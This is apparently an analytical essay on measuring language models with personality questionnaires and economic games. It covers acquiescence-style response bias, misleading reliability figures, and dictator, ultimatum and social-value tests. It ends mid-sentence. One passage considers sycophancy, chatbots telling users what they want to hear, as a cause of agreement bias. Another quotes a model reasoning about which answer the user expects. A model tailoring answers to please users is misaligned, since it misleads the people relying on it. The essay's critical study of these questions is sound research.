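Suppose a model's mean answers on a scale from 1 to 5 are 4.2 for forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.8 for reverse-keyed ones. It agrees both that it is talkative and that it is quiet. Its trait score θ is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, barely above neutral, and its bias b is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = +1.0. It would score 4.2 on a test with only forward-keyed items and 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 on one with only reverse-keyed items, so a researcher could describe the same model as an extravert or an introvert, depending on the choice of items. The usual scoring gives θ + (1 − 2p)b, where p is the share of reverse-keyed items, so the bias cancels only when half the items are reverse-keyed.

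With many respondents, the correlation between F and R shows whether they differ more in trait or in bias. If they differ mainly in trait, those with a high F have a low R, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R rise and fall together. When trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance is

Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

where σ_b² and σ_θ² are the variances of the bias and the trait across respondents. Ignoring noise, F and R each have a variance of σ_b² + σ_θ². Dividing the covariance by this sum gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias, (1 + ρ)/2. A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in trait, and a correlation of +1 means that they differ only in bias.

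### People differ in traits, models in bias

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models without persona prompts. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary models tested in April 2026, including three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2. The researchers asked each item in a new conversation at temperature zero and counted each model as one respondent. They compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people. Between 40 and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed.

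The correlations between forward and reverse means had opposite signs in the two groups:

| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

For neuroticism, the formula gives a bias share of (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84%, in models and (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9%, in people. The last column leaves out five models that gave the same number to all 300 items, and the bias share there is still about 78 to 87%.

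These shares describe differences between models, so the 84% for neuroticism doesn't mean that 84% of a model's score comes from bias. If every model had a true agreeableness of 4 and only their biases differed, the bias share would be 100%, even though all the models were agreeable.

The models' estimated traits were mostly close to the midpoint, so the models don't look especially agreeable or extreme on any other trait. But the method itself produces some of this clustering. A model that ignores the content and answers 5 every time gets an estimated trait of exactly 3. A strong bias can also hide a real trait, as well as imitate one, because answers can't go past the ends of the scale. By the formula, a model with a trait of 4 and a bias of +2 should average 6 on forward-keyed items and 4 on reverse-keyed items. Since the highest possible answer is 5, it averages 5 and 4 instead, and the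 estimates become a trait of 3.5 and a bias of 1.5.

Another limitation is that Meyer and colleagues counted different sizes of the same model family as separate respondents, though these models are probably more alike than two unrelated people. They also ran the models at temperature zero, which hides near-ties between answers and might make a small bias look larger than it would in ordinary use. They think a higher temperature is unlikely to change such large effects much.

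### Why a biased test can look reliable

Once the tester has reversed the scale for reverse-keyed items, a tendency to agree raises the scores on forward-keyed items and lowers the scores on reverse-keyed ones. Bias then makes two items move together if they have the same keying, and apart if they have opposite keying. Averaged over all pairs of items, the covariance is approximately

σ_θ² + (1 − 2p)²σ_b²

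If a test has no reverse-keyed items, response bias counts in full toward the score, as if it were a trait. If a quarter of the items are reverse-keyed, a quarter of the bias's contribution remains, and if half are, almost none does. If models differ mainly in bias, their answers should look consistent on tests with all items keyed in the same direction and inconsistent on balanced tests.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in 29 instruments. Five were the Big Five scales, and the other 24 came from a set of questionnaires and behavioural tasks about risk that 1,507 people had already completed. Instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had a lower average correlation between items, and this relationship was stronger in models (−0.95) than in people (−0.41). On one-sided tests, which had no or almost no reverse-keyed items, the models' average correlation between items was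 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced tests, the average correlation fell to about zero and alpha was negative, as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. People were less consistent than models on the one-sided tests and more consistent on the balanced ones.

The relation held in all ten versions of the procedure, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. Some versions kept earlier items in the prompt, reversed the order of the answer options, or used the probabilities of the possible answers instead of generated text.

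So a high alpha on a one-sided questionnaire is no evidence that a model has the trait. Meyer and colleagues also call for a re-evaluation of the reliability figures that Serapio-García and colleagues published, but this criticism is weaker because that study used the same 300-item questionnaire, on which bias mostly cancels out. With 40% of items reverse-keyed, only (1 − 0.8)², or 4%, of the bias variance remains. A tendency to agree can't have produced GPT-4o's high alphas. The characters it was playing are a better explanation. The base version of Llama 2 70B, whose alphas were near zero or negative, looks much more like a biased respondent.

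Stable scores don't rule out bias either. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 questionnaires in Russian to 22 models, including DeepSeek-V4, and compared the scores across repeated runs and temperatures. Big Five scores were very stable, depression and anxiety scores were less so, and neuroticism was high in almost all the models. The researchers say their "psychological profiles" are only patterns of answers. Every question on the GAD-7, one of the anxiety questionnaires, is about how often the respondent has had a symptom. A model that tends to choose higher numbers would look anxious on it, and the score alone can't rule out that explanation.

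### Choices about risk

Response bias can also affect tasks that give models choices instead of asking them to describe themselves, because the options have labels and positions. Suppose a task offers a safe and a risky lottery, and the risky one is always option B. A model that tends to pick B regardless of its content will appear to be risk-seeking. The equivalent of a reverse-keyed item is a problem in which the risky lottery is option A, because a model will switch to A only if it was choosing B for the risk.

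The models' choices on behavioural tasks, like their questionnaire answers, were no longer consistent under balanced keying. The models' absolute bias averaged 0.51 on the risk instruments that had both kinds of item, compared with 0.30 on the personality scales. Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests, and how people answer them, than about risk tests.

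The results of these tasks are harder to interpret than those of the questionnaire. In one task, the risky option was in a different position for gains than for losses. People often avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. A model that had learned this pattern would choose the safe option for gains and the risky option for losses. Since those two options were in the same position, the analysis would count a real risk preference as a bias toward that position.

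### Larger and newer models

Among the open-weight models, size was only weakly correlated with absolute bias. The correlation between absolute bias and the logarithm of parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

The ten proprietary models were significantly less biased than the open-weight models on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average of all the people, and every group of models was clearly more biased than that average. They averaged because it removes noise from the human answers, but it also lets people who tend to agree cancel out people who tend to disagree, so it sets a standard that many individual people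 would fail.

For 14 instruments with both kinds of item, the researchers drew each model's profile twice, once from forward-keyed items and once from reverse-keyed items. The two profiles differed more in open-weight models than in proprietary ones. The average absolute bias was 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.09 for the average person. Even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had noticeably different profiles from the two sets of items. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions about proprietary models in general, and all ten are older than the leading models of December 2026.

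*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 47 text-generating models, including newer ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The models answered 68 questions about work in the role of 100 real Lithuanian employees. Overall, the median model agreed only slightly more than people did, by 0.21 human standard deviations. But its forward and reverse means were 1.20 points apart, compared with 2.00 in people. By the formulas above, that puts the average trait 0.6 points above the midpoint for the models and 1.0 for people. The models also chose the midpoint more often, in 38% of answers compared with 21%. So the typical error was to give a muted version of the human answers, with little net tendency to agree. Because the models were answering as specific people, we can't infer that their bias is also small by default.

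### What could cause the bias

Sühr and colleagues had earlier found a gap between forward and reverse scores, which they call *agree bias*. On a five-point scale, it equals F − (6 − R), or twice the bias b, so their results correspond to biases of 0.3 for GPT-4 and about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's agree bias was larger than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. A 2023 workshop version of this work, *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?*, had already concluded that researchers can't interpret models' results the same way as people's.

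All three of those models leaned towards agreeing. An obvious possible cause is *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, which training on human preferences can encourage. Meyer and colleagues reject this explanation because some models in their larger sample leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. This is a good argument against sycophancy as the general cause, though sycophancy might still contribute in the models that lean towards agreement.

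Other work suggests that models don't simply share the human habit of saying yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, two-answer questions about legal texts. In English, replacing a neutral question (is this clause valid or void?) with a yes/no question (is this clause valid?) made the second answer ("void" in the neutral version, "no" in the other) 31 to 203% more common. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" even when it signals agreement.

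That conclusion is doubtful. Under the neutral wording, Llama 3.1 8B gave the first answer 2,915 times. To be consistent, it should have said "no" 2,915 times when asked whether it disagreed with that answer, but it did so only 1,390 times. The other four models also said "no" too rarely to be consistent. A tendency to choose the second answer, however the question is worded, fits the counts better.

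Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias tended to keep its direction and size from one scale to another, so noise is an unlikely cause. The bias was most stable within a questionnaire and less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks, so a single bias figure for a model may not apply to a very different kind of test.

Negation does not seem to explain the pattern, although many reverse-keyed items contain words like "not", which models handle unreliably. When Meyer and colleagues used only reverse-keyed items without negation, the correlations between forward and reverse means changed by between −0.03 and +0.08 and stayed positive. The pattern also appeared on an impulsivity questionnaire in which only one of 30 items has an explicit negation.

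However, a model can misread a reverse-keyed item that contains no negation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested models that return a probability for each point on the scale instead of writing an answer. One of them, Microsoft-Decision-1, gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average of 3.86, compared with 1.86 for people. It seemed to treat most such items as forward-keyed. This kind of misreading makes a trait look like a bias. If a model with an agreeableness of 4 treats every reverse-keyed item as forward-keyed, both of its means are 4, and the formulas give a trait of 3 and a bias of +1.

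If misreading were the main cause, a model's apparent bias should change direction between traits. For example, a model that described itself as kind and calm would seem to lean towards agreement on agreeableness items and towards disagreement on neuroticism items. Meyer and colleagues found that the bias was stable within questionnaires, which counts against misreading as the main cause. They don't propose another cause, and because they tested only models trained beyond the base stage, their results can't show whether the bias was there before that training.

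### Bias and desirable answers

The large role of response bias may seem to conflict with evidence that models give desirable answers, because response bias by definition ignores what an item says, while choosing the answer that looks good requires taking the content into account. Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the Big Five traits merged into one and that instruction tuning moved scores in the desirable direction. The main dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found was also related to desirability.

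The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the answers. A model that gives desirable answers will agree with "I keep my promises" and disagree with "I break my promises". Its forward and reverse answers move in opposite directions, so the decomposition counts this as trait. Bias could then account for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, and desirable answering for much of the remaining 10 to 19%. The decomposition can't separate desirable answering from any real difference in kindness or calm within that remainder.

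Whether agreement bias or desirable answering makes trait scores rise and fall together depends on the questionnaire. If most items for every trait are forward-keyed, a model that tends to agree gets high scores on all the traits, and this bias alone can produce the pattern. If the questionnaire balances forward- and reverse-keyed items, agreement bias mostly cancels out, and desirable answering becomes the more likely explanation.

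A personality score can also reflect a mix of desirable answering and a tendency to agree. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) examined how models shift their Big Five answers in the desirable direction when they can infer that they are taking a personality test. GPT-4's answers shifted by 0.81 points with the standard items and 0.38 points when all items were reverse-keyed, so about half of the shift depended on the direction of the wording. But making all the items forward-keyed had no significant effect, although it should have increased the shift if the two biases simply added together.

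There is evidence that models differ in more than response bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as morality, concreteness and emotional tone, collecting each rating five times. They separated the variation in ratings into differences between words that the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's unusual ratings of particular words, and noise. The unusual ratings accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how strongly it is associated with a gender. A model's unusual ratings on one quality were also easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other qualities than from those of other models.

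The models differ in stable ways that a general tendency to rate high or low can't explain. These differences aren't evidence for the Big Five, since a model can rate thousands of words in its own way without being more extraverted than another. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict what a model does in other tasks.

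## What models do in dictator and ultimatum games

When asked to divide a sum of money, many language models give away about half and some give away nothing. Economists have a standard method for inferring people's preferences from such choices, and several research groups have applied it to models.

### When a choice reveals a preference

If a woman chooses an apple over a pear at the same price, an economist concludes that she prefers apples. That inference holds only if she understands the options, gets what she picks, and cares about the difference. Her choices must also be consistent, so she shouldn't take the pear from the same bowl tomorrow for no reason. Experimenters pay people real money largely so that the outcome matters to them.

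A model that divides 100 dollars gets no money and has nothing to spend it on. Whether it gives 50 or 0, only the text of its answer changes. People give similar amounts in real and hypothetical dictator games, but they have spent money before and can imagine what they would be giving up. A model may simply be choosing the reply that sounds more appropriate.

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) accept that models don't want anything in the human sense. They use "preference" for a stable pattern in a model's choices that a utility function can describe. This definition is reasonable, but it doesn't require that the outcome matter to the model, so whether a model has a preference depends on how consistent its choices are. If the pattern changes when the payoffs stay the same, the model has little that could be called a preference.

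### What an equal split implies

The most common utility function for such games comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999. A player who gets x while the other player gets y has the utility

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The player likes money but dislikes inequality. α is the penalty for each dollar the player is behind, and β is the penalty for each dollar ahead.

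Suppose a dictator gives away a share g of the pot. As long as g is at most half, the dictator is ahead by 1 − 2g, and the utility is

U = (1 − g) − β(1 − 2g) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

Giving away another dollar costs the dictator a dollar but narrows the gap by two. If β is above 0.5, the narrower gap is worth more than the dollar, so the dictator keeps giving until the shares are equal. If β is below 0.5, the dictator gives nothing. (At exactly 0.5, every gift up to half is equally good.)

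Beyond half, the dictator is behind, and the utility becomes

U = (1 − g) − α(2g − 1) = (1 + α) − (1 + 2α)g

When the gift g is more than half, the dictator's utility falls as g rises for any α of zero or more, because each extra dollar given leaves the dictator with less money and widens a gap the dictator dislikes. To explain such a gift, α would have to be below −0.5, which would mean the dictator enjoys having less than the other player.

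In the ultimatum game, a responder who is offered a share s below half gets s − α(1 − 2s) by accepting and 0 by rejecting. The responder therefore accepts if

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

With an α of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/2, so the responder rejects offers below 25%, and with an α of 1, it is a third. The threshold approaches half as α grows but never reaches it, so a proposer has no reason to offer this responder more than half.

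A dictator's equal split therefore shows only that β is at least 0.5, if the function applies at all. A β of 0.6 and a β of 0.9 would both produce that split, and so would a learned norm of splitting equally, without any dislike of inequality.

Experimenters could learn more by changing the price of giving, for example by tripling every dollar the dictator gives away from a pot of $100. A dictator with a β of 0.6 would then give $25, leaving both players with $75. One who follows the rule "hand over half" would give $50, leaving the dictator with $50 and the recipient with $150. But a dictator who has learned the rule "make the outcome equal" would also give $25, so this experiment wouldn't separate every norm from a preference.

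### Equal splits in open-weight models

Cook and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, including Phi 4, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 and several versions of Mistral. In the main experiment, each model had no persona prompt and gave 120 answers across different pot sizes and three descriptions of the game. In one description, the model divided a pot with the user. In another, it was "Player A" and divided the pot with "Player B". In the third, it advised Player A.

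Most models tended to offer about half in at least some versions of the games. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little. The size of the pot made almost no difference, which Cook and colleagues take as evidence of a consistent preference. The Fehr-Schmidt function predicts this, since multiplying all the payoffs by ten leaves the best share unchanged, but so does a rule of giving half.

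The description of the game mattered much more for some models. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% as an adviser, 16% when it shared the pot with the user and 44% when it was Player A. The adviser's low offer is easy to explain, because only that prompt reminded the model that Player A's objective was to get as many points as possible. The gap between 16% and 44% is harder to explain, since the payoffs were the same and neither prompt set a goal.

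OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended slightly more than half even as advisers instructed to maximise Player A's points. An adviser has no payoff of its own to weigh against anyone else's, so the equal split here looks more like an answer the models associate with the game than a preference about outcomes.

The models may also have misunderstood the game. Player B could still reject the offer in this version, but Player A would then keep the whole pot, so a selfish Player A should prefer a rejection. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%, and Gemma 3's explanation for its low offer was that the other player would probably accept "something rather than nothing". Both explanations treat rejection as a loss for Player A, as it would be in the ultimatum game. A model's explanation isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer, but if the models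 did confuse the two games, neither the equal splits nor the zeros measure β.

### How strong is the aversion to inequality?

Cook and colleagues also estimated the parameters, which they report as logarithms and with the two Greek letters swapped. Converted to the notation above, β was between 1.5 and 3.7 in eight models and 0.17 in Llama 4 Maverick. They couldn't estimate it for Gemma 3, whose answers never varied. They compare these figures with an estimate of about 0.42 for people, and conclude that most models are notably more averse to inequality than people are.

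A β of 3.7 implies that a player who is ahead should want to burn their own money, even though nobody else would receive it. For each dollar burned, they lose 1 in money and gain 3.7 from the smaller gap. Fehr and Schmidt ruled this out by assuming that β is below 1.

The data don't require such high values. In the statistical model that Cook and colleagues used, the probability of an offer is proportional to e^(U/λ), where λ is the amount of noise. Below half, U rises with the offer at a rate of 2β − 1, and above half it falls at a rate of 1 + 2α. The probabilities therefore depend only on two numbers,

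(2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ

and two numbers can't determine three unknowns. For OLMo 2, the published estimates are equivalent to a β of 3.7, an α of 1.1 and a λ of 0.37. A β of 2, an α of 0.25 and a λ of 0.18 predict almost exactly the same offers. The experiment does show that β is above 0.5 in the eight models, provided the function applies, but the size of the difference from people has little meaning.

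### Removing the social setting

Cook and colleagues tested how easily the choices change by disguising the game as an ordinary commercial decision, such as a landlord deciding how much to lower a tenant's rent or a trader deciding what discount to offer a buyer of foreign currency. In each case, the decision-maker earned the most by offering nothing.

In two versions about rent, OLMo 2's typical offer fell from 53% to 22% in one and 6% in the other, and Phi 4's fell from 52% to 16% and 6%. Gemma 3's rose from nothing to about 13%. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions. In another version, about a traveller selling leftover yen, Phi 4 recommended a discount of about 53% for an acquaintance and almost the same for a best friend.

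The earlier generosity could be real even though the model gave less in a different setting. Plenty of people would share a windfall with a stranger but not give a bank half of their savings, and few would sell an acquaintance their yen at half price. In the human studies, students also behaved differently when they had earned the money they were dividing. But the Fehr-Schmidt function contains only payoffs, so a single β can't describe a model that gives half in one setting and 6% in the other.

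The researchers also altered the models' internal activity directly, using a *control vector*, a direction in that activity that they could strengthen or weaken. They ran many pairs of prompts about the currency trader that differed in only a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in internal activity. Adding a multiple of this difference while a model played the ordinary dictator game changed its offers. In Phi 4, OLMo 2 and Mistral Small 3.2, a push towards "rational" moved offers towards zero and a push towards "fair" moved them towards half. Gemma 3 offered an equal split only under an extreme push.

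A direction found in one game had the expected effect in another, which is some of the better evidence that the answers depend on more than the surface wording. However, the researchers built the direction from the difference between two instructions, so it may work much like an extra line in the prompt that tells the model to be fair. If so, the result shows that models have a usable concept of fairness, but not what they do by default.

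The same paper used a job-search task to try to measure patience. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and a job offer at some wage. A worker who accepts the offer earns that wage every day from then on. There is also a small chance each day that the worker dies. A patient worker waits for a better wage, so the lowest wage the worker accepts implies a discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar received tomorrow.

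The larger models usually had a clear minimum wage they would accept, but nearly every model sometimes accepted less than the unemployment benefit. The smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost anything. Average daily discount factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at 0.8, 100 dollars in ten days is worth only about 11 dollars now, which would be extraordinarily impatient for a person. For the same model and description, the estimates typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. When the task was about a job instead of selling an asset, the discount factor rose by 0.46 in Mistral Small 3.1 and fell by 0.38 in Phi 4. So models that split money equally in a simple game didn't choose as consistently in a task that required some calculation.

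### Playing a character

Early studies generally found that the models behind ChatGPT played such games like typical people, or more generously. Later studies that assigned characters to models have given less reason to think models can replace human participants.

*Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) had GPT-4o and open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3 families play the dictator game as randomly generated characters, each with an age, income, occupation and personality type. Both players started with the same amount of money, and the dictator received an extra sum to share. The other player was a stranger, a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards, or a friend. In some games the dictator could also take money.

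Most models' gifts clustered at nothing and at half. In Engel's collection of human experiments, 36% of people gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything, with the rest spread in between. The Fehr-Schmidt function predicts gifts only at zero and half, so in this respect it describes the models better than people. But a model that alternates between the textbook selfish answer and the textbook fair answer would produce the same two clusters, so the better fit is limited evidence for the function.

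Most models gave more to friends and to strangers they would meet later, as people do. The characters' own attributes had no consistent effect. Characters with higher incomes gave more in the Llama and Gemma families and less in the Phi and Qwen families. Llama 3.1 405B matched the direction of the human findings on 10 of 14 factors, while GPT-4o matched it on 2. Some models also made many arithmetic errors. Only about 5% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers gave the correct payoffs, and Ma excluded the rest.

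Cook and colleagues found similarly weak effects with 60 detailed characters. The character being played explained no more than 6% of the variation in offers for six of the seven models in that analysis, but about 65% for Gemma 3. Changing the character often changed a model's explanation but not its offer. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45% and justified it with her professional experience.

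### Comparing the two games

Comparing the two games helps show why players offer what they do, because the other player can reject the offer only in the ultimatum game. A player who only wants an equal outcome offers half in both games, while a selfish player who fears rejection gives nothing as a dictator and more as a proposer. People on average give something as dictators and more as proposers, showing a mixture of the two.

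A player with sensible preferences about the outcomes should not offer less in the ultimatum game, where the responder can reject the offer, than they would give in the dictator game. They would like the division from a smaller offer no better, and the responder would be at least as likely to reject it. This assumes only that raising an offer doesn't make rejection more likely, and that the player likes the division they would choose as dictator at least as much as both players getting nothing.

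Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran this comparison on ten models between February 2025 and January 2026. They adapted the instructions from an experiment in villages in Northeast India, with pots from 20 to 200,000 rupees. In half of the trials, the prompt also gave the model 493 rupees of existing wealth. Each model answered 150 times in each of the 20 conditions. The table shows the average share each model gave away across the five pot sizes.

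| Model, as named in the paper | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |

(The paper's list of model identifiers gives GPT-5 for the model it calls GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 for the one it calls Opus 4.1.)

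Only the first five models offered more when the responder could reject the offer. Polachek and colleagues say that the other five failed to distinguish between the games. That fits Sonnet 4.5 fairly well, but GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 distinguished between them very clearly, in the wrong direction, by offering less when the responder could reject the offer. A model motivated purely by fairness would give about half in both games, but none of the ten did.

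The prompts may explain some of the reversal. Both told the model that the smallest possible offer would earn it the most money, but the ultimatum prompt gave a much longer argument for this, including why a responder should accept any positive amount. A model that tends to follow suggestions in its prompt would then offer less in the ultimatum game. The prompts also promised cash and told the models to respond as if they were human, so the experiment didn't quite test their default behavior. When the instruction to respond as a human was repeated at the end of the ultimatum prompt, Kimi K1.5's offers rose by about 30 percentage points.

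If DeepSeek-R1's published reasoning reflects how it chose its offer, the choice depended at least partly on which reply the user seemed to expect. The reasoning, written before the model divided 20 rupees, mentions that people often reject offers below 20%, then goes back and forth between 1, 5, 8 and 10. It includes the words "maybe the user wants to see if I understand the game theory solution" and also raises the possibility that the user wants a human-like answer.

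Even the models that passed the comparison were erratic. As the pot grew from 20 to 200,000 rupees, GPT-5.1's average gift in the dictator game went from 46% to 39%, 13%, 27% and then 47%. In the Indian experiment, people's offers in the ultimatum game fell steadily, from 24% of that experiment's smallest pot to 12% of its largest. No obvious motive would make someone generous with 200 rupees, stingy with 2,000 and generous again with 200,000.

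### Offers above half

Some models offer more than half the pot, which neither a dislike of inequality nor a realistic fear of rejection can explain. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game without persona prompts, with pots of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a human, and the opponent was either a human or another AI. They ran each combination at least 50 times.

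Models' average offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 68% for Llama 3.2 3B, with Mistral 7B at 62%. Offers also varied widely between situations. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a human. Gemma 3 27B, which gave nothing in Cook and colleagues' dictator game, offered another AI about half of a $10 stake but only about 5% of a $10,000 stake. When it advised a human who faced an AI, its recommended offer instead rose with the stake, from almost nothing to about 86%, according to the researchers' regression.

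Araujo and Uhlig call offers above half an "altruistic mode" and suggest that training models to be polite and helpful may have caused it. But the models' explanations mostly mention the risk of rejection. Mistral 7B, for example, generated advice to keep 1 dollar and give the AI 9 to make acceptance more likely. In the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig say that the altruistic offers actually reflect this risk.

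If so, the models judged the risk badly, because any responder the Fehr-Schmidt function describes would accept an offer of half. The models' own answers as responders also suggest this. The researchers asked each model for the lowest share it would accept. Llama 3.3 70B would have accepted about 2% of 10 dollars from another AI, but it offered another AI about 92% of the same amount. For the risk of rejection to explain that offer, the model would have to believe that the other AI was far more demanding than itself.

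Advice to offer too little was just as costly. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs advised humans to offer an AI about 10%. When the model was the AI receiving a human's offer, it demanded between about 13 and 27%, depending on the pot, so it would have rejected the offer it recommended. The researchers calculated that a human who followed its advice would have earned nothing, assuming the AI on the other side behaved like the model giving the advice.

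The thresholds also give a rough estimate of α, because the earlier formula can be rearranged as α = s/(1 − 2s), where s is the lowest acceptable share. Average thresholds of 0.2% for GPT-5 mini, 10% for Llama 3.3 70B and 47% for Mistral 7B give α values of about 0.002, 0.12 and 7. But each model's threshold changed with the pot and with who was playing, so these values summarise a set of prompts and shouldn't be treated as constants of the model.

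More recent products look less extreme. Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini, and found average offers between 30 and 47%. All five offered more to humans than to AIs, by 4 to 25 percentage points, and demanded more when acting for a human. Gu credits alignment training with bringing the models closer to human norms, and suggests that they behave as if they were human. Alignment training is a plausible explanation, but the comparison can't isolate its effect, because these were finished consumer products and the earlier six were mostly small open models. Average offers in the human range aren't enough to show that the models behave as if they were human, since a model could also produce them by repeating descriptions of human bargaining in its training data.

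### The equal split as a rule

A manager who uses a model to divide a bonus pool may not care whether the model dislikes inequality or has merely learned to split things evenly. If it reliably gives equal shares unless told otherwise, that is a real and useful fact about the model. People may even want models to split evenly. In two experiments with 2,658 participants, Niszczota and Antoniou found that people disapproved when a model acting for a human gave away less than half in the dictator game.

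This is a good reply to the complaint that the choices reveal no true preference, because it replaces a claim about motives with one about regularity, which is easier to test. It has some support, since OLMo 2 and Phi 4 kept offering close to half across pot sizes and across all three descriptions of the plain dictator game.

But a model that answers one prompt consistently may answer differently when the details change. In Polachek and colleagues' dictator game, Sonnet 4.5 gave away exactly half of 200 rupees and exactly a fifth of 2,000 rupees, in all 300 trials at each amount. Repeating the test with only the smaller amount would not have revealed that the share changes with the larger one. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 stopped splitting the money equally when the same payoffs came with a story about rent. So the manager would need to test the model on bonus pools of realistic sizes, with the instructions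 it will have at work.

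## How social value orientation is scored in models

Social value orientation (SVO) is how much weight a person gives to another's payoff. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the usual test, the Slider Measure. It varies the price of giving, which a single dictator game keeps fixed.

### Six choices and an angle

The Slider has six primary items. Each item lists nine pairs of payoffs, and the respondent picks the pair they like best. In each pair, one payoff goes to the respondent and the other to an anonymous person. The table shows the first and last pair of each item. The seven pairs in between are evenly spaced, apart from rounding.

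| Item | First pair (self, other) | Last pair (self, other) | What the respondent trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | Nothing: helping the other person is free |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | Nothing: both payoffs rise together |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | Each point given up adds 0.43 for the other |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | Each point given up adds 2.43 for the other |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | Each point given up adds 1 for the other |
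| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | Each point given up adds 2.33 for the other |

To score the test, the researcher averages the six payoffs to self and the six payoffs to the other person, and converts them to an angle:

angle = arctan((mean other − 50) / (mean self − 50))

For example, a respondent whose choices average 85 for self and 75 for the other scores arctan(25/35), or 35.5 degrees, which counts as prosocial. The prosocial range runs from 22.45 to 57.15 degrees. Scores above that range count as altruistic, scores from −12.04 to 22.45 as individualist, and scores below −12.04 as competitive.

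The boundaries between categories lie halfway between the scores of neighbouring ideal types. Someone who always maximises their own payoff will score between −7.82° and 7.82°, depending on their choice in item 1, where their own payoff is the same for every option. Someone who always maximises the two people's combined payoff will score between 37.09° and 52.91°, depending on their choice in item 5, where the combined payoff never changes. The boundary between individualist and prosocial, 22.45°, is the midpoint of 7.82° and 37.09°. Murphy and colleagues recommend using the angle rather than the category.

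The test works well in people. When 46 people took it twice, a week apart, their two angles correlated at 0.915 and 41 of them stayed in the same category. About 60% were prosocial and most of the rest were individualist. In a second study, the angles of 100 people correlated at 0.24 with cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by not cooperating but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. The angle predicted cooperation about as well as broad personality traits predict specific behaviour.

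Like an equal split in the dictator game, a prosocial score doesn't show whether someone wants equal payoffs or the largest total. Somebody who always makes the two payoffs as equal as possible scores 37.48, which is inside the range for maximising the total. Nine optional secondary items separate the two motives. Each offers a range of allocations that includes an equal split. A person who wants equality chooses an allocation near the equal split, while a person who wants the largest total usually chooses one end of the range. Among 79 consistently prosocial people, 54% were closer to wanting equality and 45% to maximising the total.

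### Scores from ignoring the payoffs

A model can get a prosocial score without taking the payoffs into account at all. The published items and the formula are enough to work out what several simple habits would produce:

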